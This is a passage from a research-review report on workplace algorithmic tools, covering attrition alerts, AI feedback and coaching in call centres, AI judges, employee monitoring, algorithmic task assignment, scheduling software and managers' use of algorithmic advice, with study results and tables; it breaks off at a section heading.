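Most of what employers and suppliers publish about tools in use is about prediction. Qualfon, an outsourcing company that runs call centres, describes a pilot in which supervisors received daily alerts about high-risk employees. It reports that the predictions were 69% to 80% accurate among the high-risk employees it evaluated. If this means that 69% to 80% of the people flagged went on to leave, the model identified leavers well, but supervisors failed to keep most of them.

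Alerts often come without useful advice. UNLEASH (2026), an HR trade publication, describes a "list trap" in which managers get ever longer lists of employees at risk of quitting but little guidance on what to do. Managers then act inconsistently and eventually stop acting.

A score can also lead a manager to treat an employee worse. Poitevin points out that a manager can't forget that the software flagged someone as likely to leave. Ben Eubanks, another analyst interviewed by SHRM, worries that managers will stop offering training to flagged employees, although opportunities to grow are a major reason to stay. An employee who was never planning to leave might then resign, and the firm would count her departure as a correct prediction.

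A firm could find out whether its alerts help or harm by scoring all employees but sending alerts to managers at only some sites, chosen at random. It should then compare quits among all employees at the two groups of sites, including those the model didn't flag, since they may notice who gets the attention. At a third group of sites, managers could receive the same number of names chosen at random. This would show whether the model's predictions reduce quitting more than a reminder to talk to people does.

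Poitevin advises reporting risk only for groups, without naming anyone. This protects employees from being labelled, but managers then have to work out for themselves whom to talk to, as the grocery managers did.

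## Do AI feedback, coaching and evaluation make workers more productive?

AI feedback can make call-centre workers more productive. At a European financial company, calls became 9% to 10% shorter after trainers began using software that analysed all of an agent's calls. At an Asian lender, debt collectors who got daily feedback from AI brought in 12.9% more than those who got it from managers. But workers did worse when told the feedback came from AI, and people may also work differently when they know AI will judge the result. Most of the evidence on output comes from phone work, where software can record nearly everything that matters, so the gains may not carry over to other jobs.

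### From three calls to all of them

A supervisor who reviews three of a call-centre agent's calls each month can easily miss a mistake the agent makes only on unusual calls. Feedback software transcribes every recorded call and checks it for errors, and some systems also suggest what the agent should have said. This feedback is meant to help the agent do better on the next call unaided, whereas an AI assistant like the one in *Generative AI in Action* helps with the task itself.

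The agents in Fouarge and colleagues' study answer customers' questions about matters such as pensions. They had a one-to-one training session of 30 to 60 minutes about every two weeks. Before the software arrived, the trainer picked three calls, wrote a report and discussed it with the agent. Both trainers and agents complained that the three calls were often unrepresentative, and they sometimes argued about the calls.

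The new software sorted every call by topic and measured how long the agent spent talking, silent or with the customer on hold. It also flagged habits such as filler words ("um") and hedges ("I think"). Trainers saw the results on a dashboard, decided what to tell the agent and delivered all the feedback themselves. A trainer could now see, for example, that an agent struggled with questions about unemployment. These made up only 1% of calls but took 15 minutes on average, compared with 8 minutes for questions about pension payments.

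The study covers 147 agents and 187,839 calls in 2023. Two teams started the new training in May and two more in July. The fifth team did not start until November, so it served as the comparison. Average handling time fell by about 60 seconds, from 636 seconds. Just over half of the reduction was in time spent talking, and most of the rest was in time on hold.

| Change in time per call | Newer agents (up to about four months) | More experienced agents |
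|---|---|---|
| Total handling time | −17% | −7% |
| Talking | −15% | −9% |
| On hold | −19% | −5% (could be chance) |
| Silence | −17% | −6% (could be chance) |

Newer agents put customers on hold less and improved most on the topics they had found hardest, which suggests the training filled gaps in their knowledge. Experienced agents saved time mainly by speaking more concisely. Customers' ratings rose by about 5%, although this result is marginally significant and customers rated only 7% of calls. There is no sign that agents got faster by cutting customers short.

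Shorter calls did not change the average number of calls agents handled per day, because these agents only take incoming calls. Some did handle more in busy periods. Judging from the data, each agent took about 200 calls a month, so saving a minute per call would free roughly three hours a month for emails and paperwork. Fouarge and colleagues did not measure how much of that work agents completed.

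The margins of error also understate the uncertainty about the size of the effect, because the statistical tests treat agents as independent even though they belonged to only four treated teams and one comparison team. Most of the comparison team were highly experienced agents who no longer took the standard training. Adjusting for experience reduced the estimated saving from 92 seconds to 60. Reassuringly, the result was similar when the researchers compared the May teams only with the July teams, who worked at a distant site and had not yet started.

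Part of the gain could also come from monitoring rather than feedback, since agents knew that trainers could now see every call.

### Separating the feedback from the label

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with 265 new employees of a large lender in Asia, who each phoned 100 borrowers a day to collect overdue payments. The company limited its AI system to reviewing five calls per employee per day, the same number that its managers reviewed. Every day for a month, each employee got an email that quoted mistakes from the previous day's calls and suggested better wording.

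The company separately randomised whether AI or a manager produced the feedback and whether the email attributed it to AI or a manager. About half of the employees were therefore misinformed about the source of their feedback. The table shows the average amount each employee collected per day, in local currency.

| | Told a manager wrote it | Told AI wrote it | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
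| AI wrote it | 11,882 | 11,212 | −5.6% |
| A manager wrote it | 10,489 | 9,994 | −4.7% |
| Effect of AI feedback | +13.3% | +12.2% | |

The difference between the rows in each column shows the effect of the feedback itself, because workers in the same column believed the same thing about its source. Within each row, the feedback came from the same source, so the difference between the columns shows the disclosure effect, the change in performance caused by telling workers that AI produced their feedback. Across all employees, AI feedback raised collections by 12.9%, and labelling feedback as AI-produced lowered them by 5.4%.

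A simpler experiment, in which everyone was told the truth, would have compared 11,212 with 10,489 and found a gain of 6.9%, but it would not have shown that the label had cancelled about half of the benefit.

The AI's emails pointed out about 24 mistakes each, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and gave more suggestions for correcting each mistake. Employees who got the AI's emails collected more money, although a longer list of mistakes isn't necessarily better. Since the AI reviewed no more calls than the managers did, its advantage must have come from how it analysed them. An AI that reviewed every call might have done even better, or it might have overwhelmed employees.

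In a survey after the experiment, employees who had been told that AI wrote their feedback trusted its quality less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. Tong and colleagues call this a psychological bias, because the AI's feedback was better. But in the same survey, employees who really got AI feedback trusted its quality much more, and this effect was about six times as large as the effect of being told that AI wrote it. Employees could apparently recognise good feedback, so fear of replacement may explain more of the disclosure effect than distrust does.

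The experiment lasted only a month, and the employees were 20 years old on average and had been with the company for about three months. It measured the money collected but not how borrowers felt about the calls. Outsiders can't easily check the results because the company's data are confidential. The source of the feedback, the previous month's collections and a few background details explain 96% of the variation in what employees collected, which is unusually high for a workplace experiment.

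### Should employers hide the AI?

On these figures, an employer would gain most by using AI and telling staff that a manager wrote the feedback, but Tong and colleagues don't recommend this. They accept that employees have a right to know when machines monitor them, and advise companies to explain what the AI is for. They also argue that a legal duty to disclose AI would not be enough on its own, because disclosure without reassurance makes workers anxious and less productive.

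This argument is weaker if the workers' fears are justified. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that call-centre agents' concern is valid, since a quarter of call-centre operators were considering replacing human agents with AI. An employee who knows that AI is learning to assess her calls might sensibly start training for another job, but she can't make that choice if her employer hides the AI.

She also has less reason to question a false correction if she thinks an experienced manager listened to the call. The lender's system had an error rate of under 1% in its pilot. At 24 corrections a day, a 1% rate of false corrections would mean about one a week.

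Employers may not be able to hide their use of AI for long either. In a survey reported by People Matters, an HR publication, about 72% of employees suspected that their manager used AI to write performance reviews, though only 18% thought their own review was mostly or entirely AI-written. The lender's experiment did not test what happens when workers discover that their employer has misled them, and the loss of trust could easily outlast the gain.

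The European company was more open. Its agents knew about the software, and trainers showed them its charts of their progress. The agents still became faster, but Fouarge and colleagues had no comparison group that was unaware of the AI, so their study can't show whether disclosure reduced the gain.

### Who benefits from an AI coach?

In *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents*, Luo, Qin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 429 sales agents to an AI coach or a human one. Middle-ranked agents gained the most from having the AI instead of a human, while the best and worst agents gained little.

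The researchers' summary, *Coaching Sales Agents?* (2020), gives different reasons for the two weak results. The lowest-ranked agents got more feedback than they could absorb, while the top agents were the most averse to taking advice from AI. In a second experiment, with 100 low-ranked agents, the researchers limited how much feedback the AI gave, and performance improved substantially. In a third, with 451 agents from the top and bottom ranks, agents whose human manager passed on the AI's feedback did better than those who had only the AI or only a human coach, and the low-ranked agents gained most. The summary doesn't report the size of these effects, so it doesn't show whether the combination is worth a manager's time.

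These results fit well with the European study, in which the newest agents gained most from the software, probably in part because trainers chose what to pass on. But low-ranked agents aren't necessarily new, and the evidence on overload is mixed, since the lender's new employees got about 24 corrections a day and still collected more. Two researchers, Luo and Fang, worked on both the sales study and the lender study, so those studies are not fully independent.

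Tong and colleagues suggest giving AI feedback to experienced employees and human feedback to new ones, because the AI label clearly reduced collections only among people who had been at the company for about three months or less. Their numbers don't support this well. The label lowered these newest employees' collections by about 770 to 830 a day, while AI feedback raised collections by about 1,420 across the whole sample. Unless the feedback helped newcomers much less than others, they would still have done better with AI feedback, even when they knew it came from AI. A company could also give newcomers the AI's analysis through a trainer, as the European firm did.

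AI coaching that goes beyond specific errors has a weaker record. According to People Managing People, an HR trade publication, a 2022 trial found that a chatbot using a narrow, structured procedure with regular check-ins helped people reach their goals about as well as human coaches did. A 2026 trial by some of the same researchers compared human and AI coaches for 114 people in a global organisation. Human coaching improved motivation, resilience and every other outcome, whereas the chatbot did no better than no coaching on any of the main measures. Newer systems that remember earlier conversations might do better. Neither result is about productivity, but they suggest that AI coaching works best with a clear goal and a set way to pursue it.

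### Working for an AI judge

An employer can also use AI to score work without giving advice. The worker then learns nothing from the AI, but knowing that it will judge her work may still change what she does. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 Americans on an online platform to write captions for 20 pictures. They randomly told each person that either ChatGPT or a college graduate would judge the captions. In both groups, a caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its picture, so having a more lenient judge did not improve anyone's chance of a bonus.

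| | Judged by a human | Judged by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Quality according to ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Quality according to human graders (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who wrote captions for ChatGPT wrote more in less time and pasted text about twice as often, which suggests that more of them got help from other software. It is less clear whether their captions were worse, because ChatGPT gave them lower grades but human graders slightly preferred them. The human graders preferred them because they liked pasted text. When they graded only captions without it, they gave the two groups similar marks.

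Almog and colleagues emphasise that both ChatGPT and the human graders gave captions written for ChatGPT lower marks than captions of the same length written for a human, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. But the choice of judge also affected caption length, so comparing captions of the same length is not fully randomised. Someone who writes 250 characters for a human may be more careful than someone who writes 250 for ChatGPT. The experiment gives good evidence that an AI judge changes how people work, but weaker evidence that it makes their work worse.

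People who expected a human judge said a high score would make them happier (4.41 out of 5, against 4.09). Pride could be one reason to take more care, though its effect might be larger or smaller in a permanent job than in a single 75-minute online session.

Employers still have a strong incentive to use AI judges because they are much cheaper. Grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT, plus a day's programming, compared with $6,480 with three graduate students. An employer that uses AI judges should also check a sample of the work by hand, or it may reward longer text without noticing that staff have started pasting it in.

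### Have attitudes changed since 2021?

People have probably become less resistant to AI in general since 2021, but it is unclear whether workers have become more willing to accept AI feedback. No published study seems to have repeated the lender's experiment, so there is no direct comparison over time.

The best evidence that resistance to AI is declining in general comes from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people. On average, consumers responded slightly less favourably to AI (by 0.21 standard deviations). The gap has narrowed over time, and for judgements of competence or performance it was close to zero in the most recent years. Resistance was also weaker in more realistic studies. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results and also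 found a small and shrinking reluctance to accept AI.

Most of these people were not employees hearing about their own mistakes. A shopper can safely ignore a chatbot's advice, but a worker may fear that bad feedback will affect her pay. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, which helps explain the difference. The meta-analysis argues that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and don't feel that the matter calls for personal treatment. Many workers probably think a performance review calls for personal treatment.

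Surveys of workers have produced mixed results. HRM Asia's *For unbiased performance management, employees prefer ‘bots over bosses’* cites a Gartner survey in which 57% of more than 3,300 employees thought humans were more biased than AI in decisions about pay. A worker who thinks so may still want to hear about her mistakes from her manager rather than from AI.

An experiment suggests that many do. In 2025, Marót, Palcsó and Szabó asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine getting feedback from a supervisor (*Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, 2026). Everyone read the same text, which praised their punctuality and told them to communicate better, but the researchers randomly varied how the supervisor had supposedly produced it. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. In the last three rows, 4 is the midpoint between making things much worse and much better.

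| | Manager wrote it | Manager wrote it, AI refined it | AI wrote it, manager reviewed it | AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would correct the mistake | 6.02 | 5.56 | 5.18 | 4.43 |
| Would ask the supervisor for help | 5.31 | 4.82 | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Expected effect on performance | 5.19 | 4.82 | 4.68 | 4.29 |
| Expected effect on motivation | 4.79 | 4.68 | 4.30 | 3.66 |
| Expected effect on the relationship with the supervisor | 4.69 | 4.22 | 3.98 | 3.23 |

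Feedback written entirely by AI scored clearly worse on all five measures than feedback written by the manager. When the manager wrote the feedback and used AI only to refine it, the scores were not clearly different from those for purely human feedback. Participants who felt more anxious about AI expected to brood more over the feedback, but their anxiety otherwise made little difference.

Even with feedback written by AI, participants expected their performance to improve slightly. They expected the greatest harm to their relationship with the supervisor. They may have been reacting to the supervisor's behaviour as much as to AI, because participants in that group read that the supervisor passed on the AI's text unchanged. At the lender, by contrast, all the emails came from the same quality control department.

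The study can't show how people would behave in a real job. The researchers recruited participants through social media and their own contacts, and only 64% correctly remembered who had written the feedback. Marót and colleagues warn that labelling the feedback so obviously may exaggerate the effect. Still, their results are compatible with the meta-analyses, because people may have come to accept that AI can assess work competently and still resent a manager who leaves the assessment entirely to it.

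## Do monitoring, task assignment and scheduling software raise output?

On average, monitoring has no clear effect on output, but it seems to have helped or hurt a lot in particular workplaces. At American restaurants, revenue rose by about 7% after software began to flag theft by waiters. At a Chinese factory, output rose by 7% to 12% when a curtain hid workers from their managers. Task-assignment software appears to have helped in a Chinese warehouse but led to more late cases at a Peruvian government agency. In a randomised trial at Gap clothing stores, productivity rose by 5% when managers gave staff steadier shifts than the usual scheduling methods produced.

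### Why watching workers could help or hurt

Electronic performance monitoring uses technology to observe, record and analyse how employees work. It may track typing speed, location or the content of emails. Feedback software depends on this monitoring, but employers can also monitor staff without giving them feedback.

Agency theory, the economic theory of hiring someone to act on your behalf, predicts that monitoring raises effort. A contract can't specify every detail of a job, so a worker partly decides how hard she works, and she may do as little as she can without risking her pay. Monitoring makes slacking riskier because it lets her employer see what she does.

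But an employee may also take monitoring as a sign of distrust and put in less effort. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, trace this objection to Frey, who thought agency theory oversimplified how people react to being watched. They also cite Stanton and Julian's finding that employees concentrate on the work their employer monitors and neglect the rest. Stress from monitoring may energise people for a while, but it may wear them down if they have no means of coping with it.

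### What the averages show

In a meta-analysis of 233 results from 70 samples, Siegel and colleagues found no relationship between monitoring and performance. They had registered their hypotheses in advance and had expected monitoring to improve performance.

| Outcome | Samples | Average correlation with monitoring | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
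| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These correlations are small. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that the average monitored worker felt more stressed than about 59% of the unmonitored ones, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. Siegel and colleagues argue that even small effects can matter when employers monitor people for hours a day over many years.

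Counterproductive behaviour includes loafing, wasting the firm's resources and humiliating colleagues. Monitoring may provoke it, but employers may also be more likely to install monitoring where staff already misbehave. Most of the field studies did not assign monitoring at random, so they can't show which came first. They could also miss a benefit to performance if struggling firms are more likely to start monitoring.

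The other large meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people and examined whether the effects depend on the reason for monitoring. Overall, monitoring had a correlation of 0.19 with stress and 0.05 with performance, though the correlation with performance could be due to chance. An enlarged version, with 94 samples and 23,461 people, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance and again found more stress. The table gives the 2020 correlations by purpose of monitoring.

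| Purpose | Performance | Attitudes to work | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal, loss prevention or profit | 0.05 (could be chance) | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| Safety or administration | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.16 (could be chance) |
| None given | −0.07 (could be chance) | −0.27 (could be chance) | 0.19 |
| Training and development | too few studies | 0.20 (could be chance) | no studies |

Workers seem to fare best when the employer monitors them for safety or record-keeping, as with body cameras for police officers, and worst when it gives no reason. But this comparison is between studies that also differed in their jobs and tasks. Siegel and colleagues made a similar comparison for performance and found no clear pattern. Monitoring without a stated purpose had a correlation of 0.03 with performance, slightly better than the −0.04 for monitoring meant to maintain performance. An employer therefore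 can't count on a good explanation to make monitoring improve performance.

There is a better case that openness protects morale. Ravid and colleagues also pooled studies that directly compared forms of monitoring, and conclude that workers have more positive attitudes when monitoring is more transparent and less invasive. Invasive monitoring includes tracking people's private messages or bodies instead of their work. However, monitoring was stressful whatever form it took.

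Much of this research is a poor guide to today's software. Half of the studies in Siegel and colleagues' analysis date from 2009 or earlier, and 24 of the 32 performance samples came from laboratories. Students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes in one experiment and folded paper aeroplanes in another. Their pay and careers did not depend on the results, which could easily weaken both the motive to impress and the fear of being caught. In field studies alone, monitoring's correlation with stress was higher (0.16), while its correlation with performance was 0.04 and could be due to chance.

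### Waiters who stole less and sold more

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants in five American chains that installed Restaurant Guard, a program that searches sales records for signs of theft. For example, a waiter can cancel a sale in the computer and keep the customer's cash. Each week, the program gave managers a report that named the waiters responsible for the most blatant cases.

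The supplier's installation team moved from area to area, so when a restaurant got the program depended on the team's schedule, not on how much its waiters stole. This makes the staggered roll-out a fair basis for comparison.

Detected theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%. Sales of drinks, which bring in about half of these restaurants' profits, rose by about 10.5%.

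Pierce and colleagues think the extra revenue came mainly from waiters selling more to make up for the money they could no longer steal. American waiters depend on tips, which they can increase by offering another round of drinks and taking better care of their tables. Tips rose by 0.3 percentage points, from 14.8% of the bill. The researchers measured tips only on card payments, which waiters can't easily misreport, so the rise suggests that service improved.

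Another possibility is that waiters had been stealing much more than the program could detect, since it flagged only theft too obvious to deny. If they also stopped stealing in subtler ways, sales they used to erase would appear in the records as new revenue, even though the kitchen cooked no more food. For this to explain the whole increase, the detected theft would have to be less than 1% of all the theft that stopped. Some of the 7% may well be recovered theft, but it is hard to believe that all of it is.

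The improvement came mostly from waiters who stayed. The same waiters sold about $2 more per hour once the program was running. Those with a record of theft became more likely to leave, but they rarely left within two weeks of a report to their manager, which suggests they quit because the job had become less lucrative. Managers also seem to have shifted work towards honest staff, whose hours rose by 2.25 a week. The published version of *Cleaning House* likewise attributes the gains mainly to changes in behaviour, not to staff turnover.

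### A curtain on the factory floor

Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a factory in southern China that was then the world's second-largest producer of mobile phones. Managers could see across enormous open floors, and computers tracked each line's output and defects. Bernstein first sent three students to work on the lines for a month. Their colleagues thought they were ordinary recruits.

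The students learned that operators had found better ways to do their jobs and were hiding them from management. Operators made a show of following the rules when managers were looking, and one said that "management sees what they want to see". Hiding a better method was easier than making a case for it to the engineers, because an operator who repeated the same task 2,400 times a shift had little time to do so and didn't have the kind of data they wanted.

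Bernstein went back planning an experiment that would make the work more visible. When the factory hung a curtain between two lines, an operator remarked, "Wouldn't it be nice if they hung up curtains all around the line", and Bernstein tested her idea instead. The factory enclosed two of its 16 lines, chosen at random, for five months. Each line had a day and a night shift, so four groups of operators worked behind curtains and 28 did not.

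| Defect-free units per hour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lines with curtains | 216 | 240 |
| Other lines | 219 | 218 |

The curtained lines gained 25 units an hour relative to the others, or about 12%. When Bernstein adjusted for lasting differences between the lines, the estimate fell to between 14 and 17 units, or 7% to 8%.

The operators might have worked harder because they felt special. Bernstein argues against this because the night shift believed the curtains were there for the day shift. Operators who began the study on nights gained about as much as those who began on days. A more serious weakness is that the result rests on only two curtained lines. Simulations by Alvarez and colleagues showed that standard tests give far too many false positives with so few treated units. Bernstein still found a significant gain after reducing each line's data to one average before the curtains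 and one after, but this corrects for repeated measurements, not for the small number of curtained lines.

Operators credited the improvement about equally to three changes. They could fix small problems on the spot, such as a broken assembly tool, and try out ideas before having to defend them. People outside the line also interrupted them less often. The drop in interruptions has little to do with monitoring, and a closed door might have achieved it too.

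With the curtain in place, managers still knew how many units each line produced every hour and how many were defective. The experiment therefore suggests that employers can gain by not watching how people work, as long as they can measure what people produce.

### Why the average is close to zero

Monitoring can change output at individual firms even if its average effect is zero. If it raises output by 10% at half of all firms and lowers it by 10% at the other half, the average effect is zero, but a manager would want to know whether it would raise or lower output at her own firm.

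Siegel and colleagues estimated how much the true correlation with performance varies from study to study, after allowing for chance. The standard deviation was 0.10. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should lie within this range:

−0.01 ± 1.96 × 0.10, or roughly −0.21 to 0.19

The range runs from monitored workers doing noticeably worse than unmonitored ones to doing noticeably better. The results from the restaurants and the factory are both compatible with it.

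The restaurant program discouraged theft, which benefits only the thief, and tips rewarded waiters for more useful work. At the factory, managers watched how operators worked, but the operators' own methods were often better than the official ones, so close observation discouraged good ideas along with bad ones. Monitoring is probably most useful where the employer knows exactly which behaviour it wants to prevent, and riskiest where workers know more about the job than the people watching them.

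Other field evidence fits this. Pierce and colleagues describe an experiment by Nagin and others in which a greater risk of audits led some call-centre workers to fabricate fewer reports of donations. *The Invisible Eye* found that call quality was better when electronic assessments were more frequent. The employer in that study measured quality directly, so agents had no reason to sacrifice it for speed. But the result is only a correlation, and better management could explain it.

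Pay may matter as much as the monitoring. Pierce and colleagues think the rise in sales probably depended on tips, and a waiter on a flat wage would have had much less reason to replace income from theft by selling more. Siegel and colleagues note that employers rarely introduce monitoring alone and often combine it with performance pay or redesigned jobs. Researchers have hardly begun to separate the effects of these changes.

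### Who gets which task

In a warehouse, a "pick list" tells a worker which items to collect. Some lists have heavier items or require more walking, so workers care about who hands them out. *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, an article in McGill University's Delve, explains that workers worry about fairness when a manager hands out the lists, even though the lists are assigned mostly at random.

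*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at an Alibaba warehouse in China. The experiment ran for 15 days in 2019 and randomly divided 50 workers into two groups (Olin Blog, 2021). According to UCLA Anderson Review, workers considered the process fairer and were more productive when an algorithm seemed to be assigning the tasks than when a person did.

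The researchers describe the result as an effect of how the employer framed the assignment, so it doesn't show that software divides work more efficiently. Workers may simply have been relieved that nobody could show favouritism. The study was also small and short, and an algorithm's reputation for fairness might not last if workers noticed that some people kept getting the heavy items.

This result is the opposite of the one at the Asian lender, where debt collectors did worse when told that AI had written their feedback. One explanation is that pickers want the same treatment as everyone else, which a machine that doesn't know them can provide, while debt collectors may want personal treatment when they hear about their mistakes. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes a similar split in earlier experiments. In some, people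 lost motivation under AI management because they thought it reduced them to numbers. In others, they became more productive because they valued its consistency, particularly if they expected a human manager to be biased.

A more recent field experiment, *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026), tested an algorithm that actually replaced the manager's judgement. The researchers worked with Peru's environmental enforcement agency, whose analysts process cases against a deadline, and randomly assigned analysts to receive their cases from a manager or from an algorithm. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm.

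Ferreira and Cermeño León point to how managers use their discretion when matching workers to tasks. A manager may know that one analyst is quick with a certain kind of case and that another is overloaded, information an algorithm may not have. This knowledge matters much less in a warehouse where any picker can take any list, which may be why the algorithm did no harm there.

The experiment in Peru also randomly gave some cases a suggested completion date. This raised the share completed on time by about 4 percentage points, almost as much as automated assignment lowered it. The agency could therefore keep relying on its managers' judgement and use software to suggest dates. A suggested date is not artificial intelligence, and employers should check whether something equally simple would solve their problem before they automate managers' decisions.

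### How a forecast becomes a short-notice shift

Shop workers often learn their hours for the next week only a few days ahead. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2016 survey in which 80% of American hourly workers said their weekly hours varied, by an average of 38% of their usual hours. Four in ten hourly workers learned their schedule a week or less in advance.

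Williams and colleagues explain how a retailer produces these schedules. To plan week 20, it starts with the store's sales or customer numbers from week 20 of the previous year. One algorithm adjusts these numbers for business trends and the weather, and another converts expected sales into hours of labour. The software gives hours to full-time staff first and divides the rest among part-timers based on their availability. Part-timers usually offer more hours than the store needs, so each gets only a few.

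This order of priority magnifies the effect of forecast changes on part-timers' hours. Suppose that a store needs 400 hours of work in one week. Full-timers get 160 of them, and 20 part-timers share the other 240, or 12 hours each. If the next week's forecast is 360 hours, the full-timers still get 160 and the part-timers share 200, or 10 hours each. The store has cut its total hours by 10%, but the part-timers have lost 17% of theirs.

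Forecasts are usually more accurate closer to the day, so retailers have a reason to publish schedules late or change them afterwards. But customers cause less of the disruption to schedules than retailers tend to assume. At the Gap stores that Williams and colleagues studied, changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Store managers blamed much of the rest on changes from headquarters, which better demand forecasts can't prevent. One manager expected a delivery of 250 boxes and got 11. Another had four days' notice of a visit by senior executives and had to add 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare the store.

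The software also saved managers less time than its sellers had promised. Managers had to edit its schedules, often extensively, because it treated workers as interchangeable and didn't account for who was good on the till.

### Steadier shifts at the Gap

Williams and colleagues tested whether steadier schedules would hurt the business, as many retailers assumed. The trial ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago, and the researchers randomly chose 19 to adopt new practices. Managers tried to keep shift times the same across the week and to give each person the same shifts from one week to the next. They promised some part-timers at least 20 hours a week, without firmly guaranteeing them. Staff could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. Some stores also got extra staff when the researchers expected this to increase sales.

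All 28 stores, including the nine in the control group, already published schedules two weeks ahead and had stopped using on-call shifts, which a store can cancel a few hours before they start. The trial therefore measured the added effect of the other changes, and moving from very unstable schedules to stable ones could have a larger benefit.

The 2018 report gave a 7% rise in median sales. *Doing Well by Doing Good*, the later journal article by Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022), gives a 3.3% rise in sales and a 1.8% fall in labour, which together raised productivity by 5.1%. The 3.3% figure is safer because it covers every store assigned to the new practices, even those where managers didn't fully adopt them. It is still a good result for a retailer. The extra staffing cost about $31,200 across all the stores, not counting the time managers spent on the changes.

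Overall turnover did not change, but experienced staff seem to have become less likely to leave. In preliminary results, people who quit the treated stores had worked there 10.8 months less, on average, than would otherwise be expected. If fewer experienced staff left, more of the newer staff must have done so. That may benefit a shop, because new hires often don't know where the stock is. Managers told the researchers that steadier schedules also improved punctuality, since people could catch the same bus every day.

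The trial gave workers more say over which days they worked and modestly reduced last-minute changes. Equitable Growth, a think tank that helped fund the study, calls the result a win for both workers and employers. But staff in the treated stores worked an average of 18.3 hours a week in the second quarter of 2016, against 19.9 in the control stores, and about half of the part-timers in both groups said they would like more hours. The 77 people promised 20 hours a week did better, going from 21 hours to 26. Some of the saving on labour came from paying everyone else for fewer hours.

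The trial also doesn't show what scheduling software does to output, because both groups of stores had it. It shows that managers could improve on the schedules they had been getting, partly by relying less on the software. One manager cut the time spent on each schedule from three or four hours to an hour and a half. Williams and colleagues argue that the algorithms go wrong because they leave out the hidden costs of instability, such as lateness, poor service and the loss of good staff. A better program would try to minimise something like this:

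cost of a schedule = wages + sales lost through understaffing + cost of instability

If scheduling software leaves out the cost of unstable schedules, it will move a shift to save a few dollars in wages even when the change costs the store more in other ways. Including that cost is not technically difficult, but the retailer has to estimate it first, and few have tried. One of the few experimental estimates is from the Gap trial, which covered 28 stores of a single chain a decade ago.

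### The cost of a faster pace

Warehouse software that warns pickers when they fall below a target speed combines monitoring with performance targets and feedback. Siegel and colleagues found signs that targets and feedback each make monitoring harder on workers.

| Correlation with monitoring | Job satisfaction | Stress | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With performance targets | −0.25 | 0.04 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |
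| Without targets | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) | −0.02 (could be chance) |
| With feedback | −0.31 | 0.27 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Without feedback | −0.10 (could be chance) | −0.02 (could be chance) | −0.02 (could be chance) |

The satisfaction figures for targets and for feedback each rest on only two samples, so they suggest a possible problem but don't establish one. They also combine very different kinds of feedback. A display showing a picker that she is 4% below target doesn't teach her how to improve, whereas the call-centre training showed agents where they were losing time. Targets can work when they are specific and people have a good way to meet them. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment in which airline captains saved fuel, especially when they had a fuel target.

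Siegel and colleagues did not examine injuries, which could be among the most serious harms of a fast pace in physical work. Output per hour does not reflect injuries, so faster picking can look like a pure gain even if more pickers strain their backs. A company could measure both output and injuries by lowering the target at some randomly chosen warehouses and comparing items picked and injuries per hour worked with those at its other sites. It would need many sites or a long trial, since injuries are far rarer than picks. It would also have to make sure that workers felt safe reporting injuries, because a warehouse where people hide them would look safer than it is.

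## Do managers decide better with algorithmic advice?

Managers generally decide better with algorithmic advice than without it, but often worse than if they had followed it. When 15 firms began to show their HR managers applicants' scores on a job test, new hires stayed about 25% longer. The gain was much smaller at locations where managers often overrode the scores. An override can still improve a decision when the manager has important information that the model lacks, but employers can't easily identify these cases.

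### Better than what?

Evidence that a tool alone beats a manager doesn't show that the manager makes better staffing decisions with the tool than without it. In the American tech-hiring experiment, AI scores predicted applicants' careers better than recruiters' scores did, but recruiters who see the AI scores may still ignore them. Managers may also feel better informed without deciding any better, because extra information can raise confidence even when it predicts nothing.

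An employer considering buying a tool needs to know whether its managers would make better decisions with it. If the employer already has the tool and is deciding whether managers should be free to override it, it needs to compare the managers' decisions with the tool's recommendations.

### What managers say about their decisions

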